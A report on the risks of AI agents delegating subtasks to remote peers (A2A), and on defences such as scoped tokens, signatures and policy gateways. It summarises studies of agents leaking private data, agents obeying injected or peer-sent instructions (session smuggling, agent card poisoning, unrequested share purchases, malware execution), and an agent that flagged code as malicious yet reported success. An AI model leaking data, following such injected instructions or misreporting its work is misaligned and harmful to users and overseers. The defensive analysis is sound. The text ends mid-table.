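# Running AI Subtasks on Remote Peers: Data Leakage, Poisoned Results and How to Limit Both

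## How an agent hands a subtask to a machine it does not control

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the situation, picks an action such as running a tool or opening a file, and reads the result before picking the next one. An agent on a laptop or an office server soon runs into limits, which *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) traces to the machine's available computing power, its tools and the context the agent can reach from it. So agents split jobs and pass some of the pieces to other agents, some of which run on machines that belong to somebody else.

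The delegator is the agent that hands a subtask to another agent, the remote peer, and uses the result. The remote peer runs the subtask on a machine the delegator does not control. The trust boundary between them is the point past which the delegator can no longer control or observe what happens to its data. The remote peer can read whatever it receives, and it can return an incorrect result that looks correct.

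Suppose a firm is quietly preparing to buy another company, and an agent on the firm's own server is doing the groundwork. Two subtasks look worth sending out: fixing the code that reads dates from the target's contracts, which fails some of its tests, and summarizing the lawsuits against the target. The code fix is easy to check, at least as far as the tests go, and the agent can strip the code of secrets because a date function works the same way no matter whose contracts it reads. The lawsuit summary is harder to check and to strip of secrets. Someone who has not read the filings cannot easily tell if the summary leaves out a lawsuit. And although the filings may be public, the target's identity is secret, and a plain request for its lawsuits has to name it.

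### The A2A protocol and the agent card

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for this kind of handover. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's builder's guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says more than 150 organisations support it. That figure is self-reported, but the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) also lists deployments by name. For instance, Celia, the system assistant on Huawei's phones, can hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps.

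The protocol has four main objects. A task is the unit of work, messages carry the conversation about it, an artifact is what the task produces, and an agent card is the file an agent publishes to describe itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to give a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which the agent takes requests, its optional features (such as streaming), the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. Each skill is a short description with keywords and sometimes example prompts. The specification describes a skill as something the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the format includes no test of this. The name of the organisation that provides the agent and a signature on the card are both optional, so a valid card may not identify its source.

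The card has no standard field for the model behind the agent, how long its operator keeps what it receives, or which other agents it may pass the work to. An operator could add these details through an extension, but the omission is deliberate. One of the protocol's guiding principles, "Opaque Execution", is that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. Ghumare tells developers that they get only a card, a task identifier and the task's states, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Vendors probably want this, since few would join a protocol that showed their prompts and tools to every customer. But it means the delegator cannot see how the work gets done or what else happens to the data.

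Other designs put more into the advertisement. Wang and colleagues propose signed capability descriptors that expire unless the peer renews them and that include machine-readable policy tags such as "no-log". Such a tag is only a promise, and the delegator still has to trust the peer to keep it because the delegator cannot look at the logs.

### One delegation from start to finish

The delegator first splits the job into subtasks. No data has left its control yet, but the split determines what each peer will need to know. The firm's agent has the target's name, the likely price and half the contract archive in its working context. If it phrases the first subtask as "fix the date parser for the acquisition review", it will reveal the acquisition to a peer that doesn't need to know about it to fix the parser.

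The delegator then looks for a peer. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that can become an internet standard), notes that this can happen before a task begins, from a fixed configuration, or during the task, when the agent finds that it needs help. In A2A, the delegator can fetch a card from a fixed path on the peer's own domain, search a registry, or use card details configured in advance. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* documentation mentions company catalogues and public marketplaces as possible registries. There is no standard registry or shared vocabulary for skills. The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* observes that tasks are matched to agents by a language model or a hand-written routing table.

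The trust boundary already matters during this search. Whoever runs an outside registry sees the query, and a query for agents that can research litigation against one named company reveals the deal before any task exists. The search also brings in a card written by a stranger. That card enters the delegator's model and determines where the work will go, which is why Ghumare advises developers to treat it as untrusted input.

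The delegator next assembles the payload, which is everything it will send for the subtask: instruction, context, files and access tokens. An A2A message consists of parts that can each hold text, raw file contents, a link to a file, or structured data, and a free-form metadata field can hold additional context. The format accepts whatever the delegator includes and has no way to mark what the subtask needs. Over-disclosure starts here, when the payload includes information that the subtask does not need or needs only in a less specific form. In the parser example, the function and the failing tests would be enough, but a careless agent might attach the whole folder, including the contracts. The payload is still inside the boundary at this point, and this is the delegator's last chance to remove anything from it.

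The next step is authentication, and the card can list the methods the peer accepts: an API key, standard web authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS. Most of these prove the delegator's identity to the peer, so that the peer knows whom to serve and bill. In the other direction, a signed card shows that nobody altered it after signing, but the delegator must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. Production addresses must use HTTPS, so an eavesdropper on the network sees only ciphertext. The encryption ends at the peer's machine, however, which usually has to read the payload to work on it.

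Sending a subtask moves its data to a machine the agent does not control, which is hard to undo. A2A has a cancel operation, but the specification requires only that the server attempt it, without guaranteeing success, and it applies to the work, not the data. The only delete operation among the protocol's core operations removes a notification address, so none of them deletes a payload.

Data can also cross to the peer more than once during the same task. A peer can pause a task to wait for more input or authorization, and each reply adds to what the peer holds. If the delegator puts passwords or tokens in these messages, every agent further along the chain can read them, so Ghumare recommends sending them through a separate channel. A2A also lets several tasks share a context identifier, which a peer may use to keep history from one task to the next. Carefully stripping the parser achieves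 little if the firm's agent then sends it to the same peer, under the same identifier, as the lawsuit request, because the peer can connect the code to the deal.

While the subtask runs, the delegator gets status updates by polling, holding a connection open, or giving the remote peer an address to notify. The peer sets each status itself, so "completed" means the peer reports that it has finished successfully. The specification also lets the peer choose which messages to store in the task's history. Both the result and most of the record of how it was produced therefore come from the peer.

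Finally, the delegator merges the artifact into its own work. The repaired parser goes into a program that runs with the firm's permissions, and the lawsuit summary goes into a memo on what the target is worth. The delegator can now inspect, run or refuse what it received, but bringing the data inside does not make it more reliable. It also becomes harder to trace. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue that text loses any label showing its origin once a language model has processed it. False but plausible data from one organisation's agent could then lead another's to make a consequential decision, and the cause would be hard to find because each side keeps separate logs. They reason from how the models work and did not measure how often this happens. Still, the risk is a good reason to check a result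 before merging it and to record which parts of the memo came from outside.

### Three arrangements

The steps stay much the same across the systems in use, but the number of parties past the boundary varies a great deal.

In the simplest arrangement, a local agent keeps its files, tools and plan on the user's machine and sends a prompt to a cloud model whenever it needs a stronger model than the machine can run. The agent usually doesn't search for a provider or read an agent card, because a developer chose the provider in advance. Whatever it sends crosses the provider's interface to one known company with terms of service. This arrangement can expose a lot of data, because an agent that does all its reasoning with a cloud model sends its working context with each call. The provider may therefore see the whole acquisition, file by file, even though nobody decided to delegate it.

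A2A suits a second arrangement, in which an orchestrator (an agent that holds the overall plan) calls agents run by other organisations. The orchestrator might send the parser to a coding service and the lawsuits to a legal research firm, and neither needs to know that the other exists. This protects secrecy better than sending everything to one provider, provided each piece reveals little on its own, but it makes oversight harder because each organisation has its own policies, logs and interests. Ko and colleagues also point out that the agents often have no common authority through which to verify one another's identities.

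Peers can also pass work from hop to hop without an orchestrator. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) gives a simplified model of such systems, including AgentNet and PANDA. A user submits a task, and the system picks the first agent by comparing the abilities the task needs with those that agents advertise. That agent splits off the part of the task it can do, does it, and chooses a successor for the rest. To decide how to split the task and which successor to choose, it uses a language model that reads the neighbours' advertised abilities and a few similar tasks from the agent's own memory. Each successor does the same until an agent judges that nothing is left to do and returns the answer to the user.

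In this model, agents pass each other a message with three parts, (*Q*, *C*, *R*), where *Q* is the user's original task, *C* is the work completed so far and *R* is the work that remains. As the message travels, *Q* stays whole, *C* grows as agents add their results, and *R* should shrink. A peer at the fifth hop that only has to tidy up some formatting therefore receives the full original request and everything the earlier peers produced. If the firm had submitted its entire acquisition review as *Q*, every agent on the route would know about the acquisition.

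When a peer passes a subtask on to a second peer, the delegator has no say in the choice and may never learn the second peer's name. Laws and colleagues note that agents may forward sensitive material without the original requester's knowledge, and that without a verifiable record it is difficult to establish later who received it. Wang and colleagues, who want personal agents on phones and laptops to delegate directly to each other, propose starting each exchange with a task contract that sets the scope, budget, deadline, privacy constraints and required level of verification. The privacy constraints bind the peer that agreed to them, but may not bind that peer's own subcontractors. Wang and colleagues have tested their architecture only in a simulator.

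The second arrangement can become the third without notice, because an A2A agent may itself be the client of another A2A agent. Under opaque execution, the orchestrator has no standard way to find this out. The legal research firm in the example could send the target's name to a translation service in another country, and the task status would still be "working" throughout.

### Kinds of peer

How much this matters depends on who runs the remote machine. An honest peer does the work as asked and uses the payload for nothing else, but it can still make mistakes, so its results need checking.

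An honest-but-curious peer does the work correctly but studies or keeps what it receives. Its results are as good as an honest peer's, so checking them will not expose it. The parser subtask reveals how somebody parses dates. The lawsuit subtask reveals that somebody is looking closely at one company, and if the request came through the firm's account, it also identifies the firm.

A lazy peer collects the fee but skips the work or runs a cheaper model than the one it advertised. It may write a parser that handles only the dates in the tests, or produce a fluent summary of filings from what its model remembers, without opening them. Its errors come from haste or a weak model, not from an attempt to plant a particular falsehood. This makes canary tasks, which are subtasks with known answers that a delegator mixes in with the real ones, well suited to catching it. Wang and colleagues propose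 them for filtering out lazy peers.

A malicious peer can choose its errors, for example by leaving out the one lawsuit that would stop the purchase, or by returning a parser that passes every test but also copies files to an outside address. Such results are called poisoned, meaning that they are deliberately false or harmful but plausible enough for the delegator to accept. In the attacker model that Laws and colleagues use for their measured attacks, a malicious agent can also change its behaviour with the situation. A peer could therefore do a hundred small jobs correctly and give a bad answer only on the job that matters, so a good record is weaker evidence against malice than against laziness. The same peer may also be curious, and could both return a poisoned summary and sell the company's name.

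The last case is an honest peer that an attacker has compromised. Laws and colleagues distinguish agents that were hostile when they joined a system from benign agents taken over at runtime, for example by prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in the text it is processing. The legal research agent is an obvious candidate because it regularly reads documents written by strangers. After a takeover, its operator is still reputable, its contract is still in force and its keys still produce valid signatures, but its answers now serve the attacker. Vetting the organisation in advance would not have caught this. A compromise after the job is finished can still expose data. If the peer kept the firm's payload, an attacker who breaks in a month later gets the target's name, even though the peer was honest when it did the work.

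## What a remote peer can learn and what it can send back

HTTPS keeps eavesdroppers out, but the remote peer has to decrypt the payload to work on it, so the peer's operator can read it. Encrypting the peer's disk does not prevent this, because the operator has that key too. Some hardware and cryptographic techniques try to let a machine work on data that its owner cannot see.

### What the payload gives away

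The instruction shows what the delegator wants, and often why. Files usually contain more than the subtask uses. A source file, for example, can include comments, its programmers' names and its original folder path. Context is hard to control because a language model often decides what would be helpful to include. Access tokens are riskier still, because the peer can use them to fetch more data. If the firm's agent attaches a token for the contract archive so that the peer can open one sample file, the peer can read every contract the token covers until the token expires.

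Agents tend to send far more than a subtask needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, including due diligence for acquisitions. The typical scenario has 29 private fields, and two experts in the relevant domain judged that the task needs only three of them. In the multi-agent scenarios, a coordinator agent hands pieces of the task to worker agents, and the benchmark records what passes between them. A run counts as a leak if even one unneeded field appears.

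Across 4,979 runs with five models, messages between agents leaked private data in 68.8% of multi-agent runs, while final answers leaked it in only 27.2%. A single agent leaked private data in 43.2% of its final answers. Splitting the work therefore made leaks in final answers less common, but agents still passed private data to each other. In one healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing. Someone who checked only final answers would have missed the leak in 41.7% of multi-agent runs, or about three in five of those that leaked.

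These figures do not apply directly to remote peers. All the agents belonged to one system, so many of the leaks would have stayed inside one organisation. Half the scenarios included an attack, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Developers might also write stricter rules for outside agents. But El Yagoubi and colleagues found that popular multi-agent frameworks generally pass messages between agents without a dedicated filter. If a developer connects one of those frameworks to an outside peer and changes nothing else, the peer will receive the same messages.

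Besides the payload, the peer sees which account or network address a request comes from, how large it is, when it arrives and how often similar ones follow. Suppose the firm's agent asks a legal research peer about a dozen companies in March, two of them in April and one of them every day in May. The peer can guess that the firm has settled on a candidate and that the deal is getting close, even if the agent words each request neutrally and removes any secrets from it.

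Questions that are harmless separately can also reveal private information together. Thousands of firms might ask about Portuguese pension rules, import duties on ceramic valves or warehouse leases in Porto. A peer that gets all three questions from one account in the same week can narrow the possible targets to very few, perhaps one. Two peers with different names but the same owner can also combine what they receive. A filter that checks messages one at a time would pass all three questions. The AgentLeak figures also exclude this kind of loss, because El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak only when a particular private field, or a paraphrase of it, appears in what they record.

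### What other agents tell it

A2A also lets a peer pause a task to request further input, and the agent that receives the request usually runs on a language model trained to be helpful.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, staged 1,488 exchanges in which one agent asks for help from another that holds sensitive data. In a typical case, a project manager's agent needs a team's total payroll for a budget. The agent with the records should give only the total, but it may add names and individual salaries. As trust between the agents rose from low to default to high, the share of exchanges in which the answer revealed more than the task required rose from 5% to 34% to 41% for OpenAI's GPT, and from 5% to 22% to 71% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

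Part of that rise comes from the design. The trust setting itself adjusts how strictly the agent refuses and how much detail it adds, so higher trust would be expected to produce more disclosure. Xu and colleagues also report that trust improves task success, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are the same as its exposure rates, so it is unclear whether they measured success separately.

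The results at low trust are more useful, because the agent then has instructions to be careful. With DeepSeek as the model, 12% of exchanges still disclosed too much under one software framework and 38% under another. Urgent or out-of-scope requests obtained excess information in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts, perhaps because a model is more cautious when a trick is obvious.

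Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated over A2A how a peer can extract information from a delegator. In its set-up, a financial assistant delegates a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asks a series of innocent-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers reveal its system instructions, descriptions of its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. There are seventeen log entries between the original request and the final reply, but in an ordinary chat window the user would probably see only the news.

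The researchers call this agent session smuggling. It exploits the trust between two agents that keep a conversation open, not a flaw in A2A, so any protocol that supports such conversations has the same problem. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. When Palo Alto Networks published it in October 2025, the company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

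Laws and colleagues do report success rates for the decentralized arrangement in which agents pass a task from one to the next. They ran AgentNet with teams of four agents on HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the facts needed for each answer among the agents so that none can solve the task alone. Each team first trained on 20 tasks, and its agents stored records of the ones they helped to solve. They then gave each team 20 new tasks, five times each, and made one randomly chosen agent malicious in each run.

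They did all this with two models, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol and the weaker, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. They also made one change to AgentNet, whose published code let agents read their neighbours' memories directly. Laws and colleagues disabled this access because past tasks may be confidential.

The agents choose the route as they go, so the task reached the malicious agent in only 63% to 74% of runs with gpt-6.1-sol and 42% to 66% with Qwen3.8-27B, depending on the attack. The scores below exclude all other runs.

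| What the malicious agent asked for | Leakage score, gpt-6.1-sol | Leakage score, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's memories of past tasks | 94% | 55% |
| Every other agent's memories of past tasks | 93% | 55% |
| The name and family of an agent's model | 66% | 52% |
| An agent's system prompts | 1% | 33% |

The scores measure how closely the extracted text matches the original, so 94% does not mean that 94 out of 100 memories leaked word for word. For a pool *M* of memories, the formula is

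Leak = (1/|*M*|) Σ *b*(*m*), summed over every memory *m* in *M*,

where *b*(*m*) is the best word-overlap score between *m* and any extracted text that resembles *m* more than it resembles the other memories, or zero if there is no such text. The pool holds only the memories that the target had retrieved as relevant to the current task, not everything it had stored. The 66% for model identity is also a text-overlap score. It mostly reflects answers that named the right family and the wrong version.

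Laws and colleagues think the system-prompt attack failed on gpt-6.1-sol because its developer probably trained it to refuse to disclose system prompts, while Qwen3.8-27B may have had less of this training. They did not test this explanation. gpt-6.1-sol kept its system prompts almost entirely secret but disclosed nearly all the relevant memories, and Qwen3.8-27B refused requests for memories more often. Perhaps developers train models to protect particular kinds of secret, and this training does little to protect other kinds. A customer's old task may not be one of the protected kinds.

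This affects the firm even if it sends its work only to honest peers. An AgentNet memory contains the original task and the work done on it, so a third agent the firm has never dealt with could later ask for that memory. The firm may also see no sign of an attack. With gpt-6.1-sol, the team answered 83% to 90% of tasks correctly during these attacks, compared with 91% when no agent was malicious.

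### What it can send back

The peer controls everything it returns, so it can simply give a wrong answer, such as a summary that leaves out a lawsuit. In a longer chain of agents, it can also pass a false intermediate result to the next agent, change the record of what earlier agents did, or rewrite the task. For example, if the firm asks for lawsuits against the target and its subsidiaries, and the second agent drops the subsidiaries from the request, every later agent can miss those lawsuits even if it does its own work correctly.

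A returned artifact can also have faults that show up only in use. A date parser might pass its tests but misread a format they don't cover, taking 03/04 as 4 March when the contract means 3 April. The firm would then have the wrong deadline.

Laws and colleagues tested five ways of corrupting a task in the same AgentNet set-up. They took the runs that the agents had answered correctly when none was malicious (91 out of 100 for gpt-6.1-sol, 38 out of 100 for Qwen3.8-27B) and measured how many went wrong when the task reached the attacker.

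| What the malicious agent does | Success rate, gpt-6.1-sol | Success rate, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a false answer directly to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Gets an honest agent to return a false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passes a false intermediate result to the next agent | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Alters the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

The 100% figure for a direct lie is unsurprising, since an agent that gives the final answer can give any answer. It also covers only the runs that reached the attacker. With gpt-6.1-sol, 71% of the runs in this test did, so about 71% of all the tasks that the team would have answered correctly went wrong. The same calculation for false intermediate results gives about 33%.

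The Qwen3.8-27B figures are less reliable. The team solved only 38% of tasks with no attacker present, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky and might have been wrong on a second try even without an attack. The 86% for false intermediate results is also based on only about 21 runs. The gap between the two models on that attack may be real, because a weaker model is less able to notice a bad input and recover, but its size is uncertain.

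A false intermediate result fails more often than a direct lie, but a careful attacker might still prefer it because it is harder to notice. With gpt-6.1-sol, runs with a direct lie took 0.4 times as long as normal and used about a third of the usual input, because the attacker ended the task early. Anyone watching running times or costs could spot that. Runs with a false intermediate result looked almost normal, taking 0.9 times as long and using 0.9 times the usual input and output. An honest agent can also end up giving the wrong answer, which hides where the error began. Laws and colleagues' auditor, which reads a signed record of the run, blamed the wrong agent more often for this attack than for any other.

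A small, plausible error lasts longer than an obvious one. If the lawsuit summary is gibberish, the delegator throws it away and asks again, and loses only a few minutes. If the summary lists eleven real lawsuits and says that the twelfth expired in 2025 when it runs until 2027, nothing looks wrong. The date goes into the memo, someone uses the memo to estimate what the target is worth, and other people quote the estimate. By then the error is surrounded by correct work, and finding it means going back to a filing that nobody thinks they need to reread. The twelfth lawsuit could be the one that should have stopped the purchase.

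A malicious peer can also choose how large to make the error. If it can guess what range of results a check treats as normal, it can keep its false results within that range and avoid the obvious errors that honest peers sometimes make.

A peer can waste other agents' time and money without making the answer wrong. Laws and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with gpt-6.1-sol. When the attacker padded the task with extra text, the agents had to read 7.7 times as much text as normal. When it kept sending the task to the least capable agent available, the task took 6.7 times as many hops and 2.7 times as long. Making itself the coordinator of the whole job and sending the task back and forth with another agent each raised the number of hops to 12.3 times the normal level. The team still answered 74% to 84% of tasks correctly, so a firm that checked only the answers might not notice the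 extra usage until it was billed.

### Returned text that the delegator obeys

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. The delegator's model may therefore follow anything a peer sends back as if it were a command.

This can happen before the firm has delegated anything. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a malicious agent that hides instructions in its agent card, which the delegator's model reads when it plans which agent should do each task. A card may not need hidden instructions. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a rogue agent whose card makes it look like the best choice for every task. A delegator that chooses agents by their cards then sends this one all the user's data, and may act on the false results it returns.

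Returned text can also lead the delegator to take actions the user didn't request. In a second session-smuggling demonstration, researchers at Palo Alto Networks had the malicious research assistant add its own requests while it worked on the market news. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares that the user had not asked for, and the user still received the news summary. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which it might have learned from public information or from the first attack.

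*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how a group of agents can carry out a harmful request that its members would refuse individually. The attacker controls only a web page or file that an agent will read. The text in it imitates an error report. The agent passes the report to the orchestrator, which mistakes it for a status message from a trusted agent. To get past the supposed error, the orchestrator has another agent run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using its legitimate powers on the attacker's behalf.

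Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, running each version of the attack ten times. In the main version, a web page leads the agents to download and run a malicious file. Its success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the framework and model. They report averages of 45% to 64% across models, but their figures for individual models imply 67% to 77% for AutoGen, apparently because they swapped two columns. Older prompt-injection methods worked at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but often ran it under this attack. In several runs, a coding agent flagged the code as malicious in warnings next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

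These models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. A malicious remote peer could still use the method, and more easily than this attacker did, because it can write its own status messages and error reports without having to fool another agent into passing them on.

Models may also be more willing to obey other agents than to obey people, though the evidence for this is weak. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when the request came from the user, from hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent. A model counted as vulnerable if at least one of six versions of the request worked. By that measure, 17 models obeyed the user, 15 obeyed the hidden text and all 18 obeyed the other agent. The paper concludes that models which resist a direct command will carry out the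 same command for a peer, but only one model did so by this measure.

Only one model, Llama 4, did that. The other 17 had already obeyed the user, so their obedience to an agent shows no special trust in agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B provide some further support, because they ignored the hidden text in the document but followed the same request from an agent. The difference between agents and documents also appears without counting the best of six attempts. The most effective single version of the request worked on all 18 models when it came from an agent and on 14 when it came from a document.

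In this experiment, the agent that received a subtask obeyed the agent that sent it. That shows how a compromised peer could take over the next peer in a chain, but it is only indirect evidence that a delegator would obey what its own peer sends back. Lupinacci and colleagues also gave the models only a brief instruction to work "efficiently and securely", because they wanted to test the models' built-in caution. More detailed safety instructions might produce better results.

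Similar weaknesses have also turned up in real organisations. Infobae reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found flaws over five months in systems used by organisations including JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies. In the method, which Mohiuddin calls a "protocol pivot", an attacker gets into one system and uses the trust between protocols to reach another that was not open to outsiders.

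The most serious flaw that Infobae describes was in a Google tool for connecting agents to databases, and it scored 8 out of 10 for severity. By changing one parameter, an attacker could make the tool send requests to an internal service. Google has since blocked the tool from contacting addresses that are not allowed. The Rapid7 flaw scored 2.7, and the company has fixed it.

Infobae's report is a press summary of flaws that a researcher found, not of break-ins by criminals. The flaws involved the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, rather than A2A. As in the experiments, one system acts on another's request without checking enough about where the request came from. Infobae adds that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

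## The case for signed credentials and audit records

Supporters of signed credentials assume that an attacker will eventually control some agent in the chain. If every agent has an identity that others can check, holds only the authority its subtask needs and leaves a signed record of its work, a compromised agent can do only limited damage, and investigators can identify it.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) illustrates the argument with data leaks. An attacker can trick an agent that can send external messages into sending out confidential documents, but the trick fails on an agent without that ability, even if the model is completely fooled. Developers therefore don't have to wait for a model that resists every attack. This approach suits remote peers because the delegator can't choose which model a peer runs.

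Current practice falls well short of this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% use shared API keys for them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a case, documented by the security company Invariant Labs in 2025, in which a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led a coding agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could access. A token limited to the public repository would have protected the private ones, even with the model following the attacker's instructions.

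### How signatures and delegation tokens work

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. Forging a signature on a new message without the private key would take more computing power than anyone has, as would finding a second message with the same hash.

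A delegation token is a signed statement of what its holder may do. The firm's agent might hold a token that lets it read and edit the whole contract archive for a month. For the parser subtask, it could give the coding peer a token to read one sample contract for an hour. If that peer uses a subcontractor, it can pass on the same permission or a narrower one, but it cannot grant access to the rest of the archive.

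Muruaga writes an agent's scope as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle (such as public or confidential) and *X* the combinations of actions it must not carry out. When one agent delegates to another, trusted software outside the model computes

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂),

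where *S*₁ is the delegator's scope and *S*₂ is what the recipient's role allows. The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it inherits the prohibitions from both.

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, which makes it worth stealing. Ganesan reports that malicious versions of Nx, a software package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a token. Designers can also bind a token to a key that its holder must prove it has, so a copied token is useless without the key.

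An attacker can sometimes do harm without forging or stealing anything, by recording a valid signed request and sending it again. To prevent this, each message can carry a number that its sender uses only once, and the receiver rejects any number it has already received. This works across several receivers only if they share a record of past messages. In the prototype described in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), each verifier can keep its own list, so a message already used at one verifier could still pass at another. Ganesan proposes a counter that must rise with every use of a key. If it doesn't rise, the service treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

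Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. It takes effect only when the services that accept the credential receive notice of it, and it cannot retrieve anything the holder has already read.

### Limiting a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a standard called the untrusted-model property. It requires that, even if an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, a well-governed system still stops the agent from exceeding the authority it received, makes a stolen credential useless outside the workload (the running program) that received it, and leaves a record that traces each action to a chain of delegation. Software outside the model therefore has to make every authorization decision, because if the model decides what it may do, an attacker who hijacks it also controls the permissions.

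Common tools do not meet this standard by default. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits on delegated authority in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, and only partial limits in the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol. The three frameworks are not presented as authorization systems, so the lack of limits is less a defect than a task left to developers.

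To show that the standard is achievable, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that is narrower than the last, expires soon and works only for the agent receiving it. The broker checks the token on every tool call and logs the action. They tested it on 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token.

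The 1.5 is the average size of the subtask in these scenarios, so it shows that the broker enforces its rules but little about how narrow real subtasks can be. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could impersonate the workload that owned it. They work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. They tested the broker without a live model. That matters little for security, since they already assume the model will behave as badly as it can, but the tests don't show whether agents can still do useful work under such tight limits.

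Muruaga tested both the security and the usefulness of a system that also limits how agents combine their permissions. An agent may have good reasons both to read confidential documents and to send external email, but the two permissions together let it leak the documents. The system records what agents do during a session, so an agent that has read a confidential file can no longer send external email. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying its contents into a new document and sending that document to a colleague.

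Before each action, a policy engine outside the model runs six checks. It confirms the agent's identity, compares the action with the agent's scope, past actions and remaining budget, and ties the request to the current task. It also requires human approval if the likely impact is high, checks that the log is working, and compares the action with the purpose the user declared at the start. If any check fails, the engine blocks the action.

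Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. One is that the "blast radius", meaning the resources a compromised agent could affect, never grows from one agent to the next, though it may stay the same. This holds provided that scopes only narrow, each agent inherits the budget its predecessors have already spent, and the system scores the risk of each resource consistently.

The other theorem states that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It holds only if the list of banned combinations is complete and stays fixed during the session, and the gateway handles requests one at a time. Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to meet. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, the success rate of data theft on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

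The main results come from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public benchmarks of prompt-injection attacks. For InjecAgent, Muruaga applied the rules to prepared cases without running a model. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate tool call to simulate a hijacked model.

| Kind of attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|
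| Data theft (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Deleting things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing things (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The direct-harm figure stays high because those attacks need only one permitted action with harmful details, such as a payment to the wrong account. An attacker can also get around the banned combinations by reading a file in one session and sending it in another. The limits also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

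All these protections depend on actions passing through a gateway that the delegator trusts. The firm's gateway can stop a remote peer from opening a second contract in the firm's archive, but not from emailing the first contract to a competitor from the peer's own machine and email account. A ban on reading a confidential file and then sending it out works well inside the firm, but when a peer outside the trust boundary reads the file, the gateway can't detect whether the peer then sends it out.

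Narrowing the peer's authority helps even less with the lawsuit summary. The peer needs only the target's name and some public filings, and it can write a false summary without exceeding its permissions.

### What a signature on the lawsuit summary proves

Suppose the legal research company returns a signed summary that leaves out the most damaging lawsuit. The firm might want to rely on four claims about the summary.

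| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The research company's key signed the summary | The signature |
| Nobody has altered it since | The signature |
| The company had authority to do the work | The delegation token |
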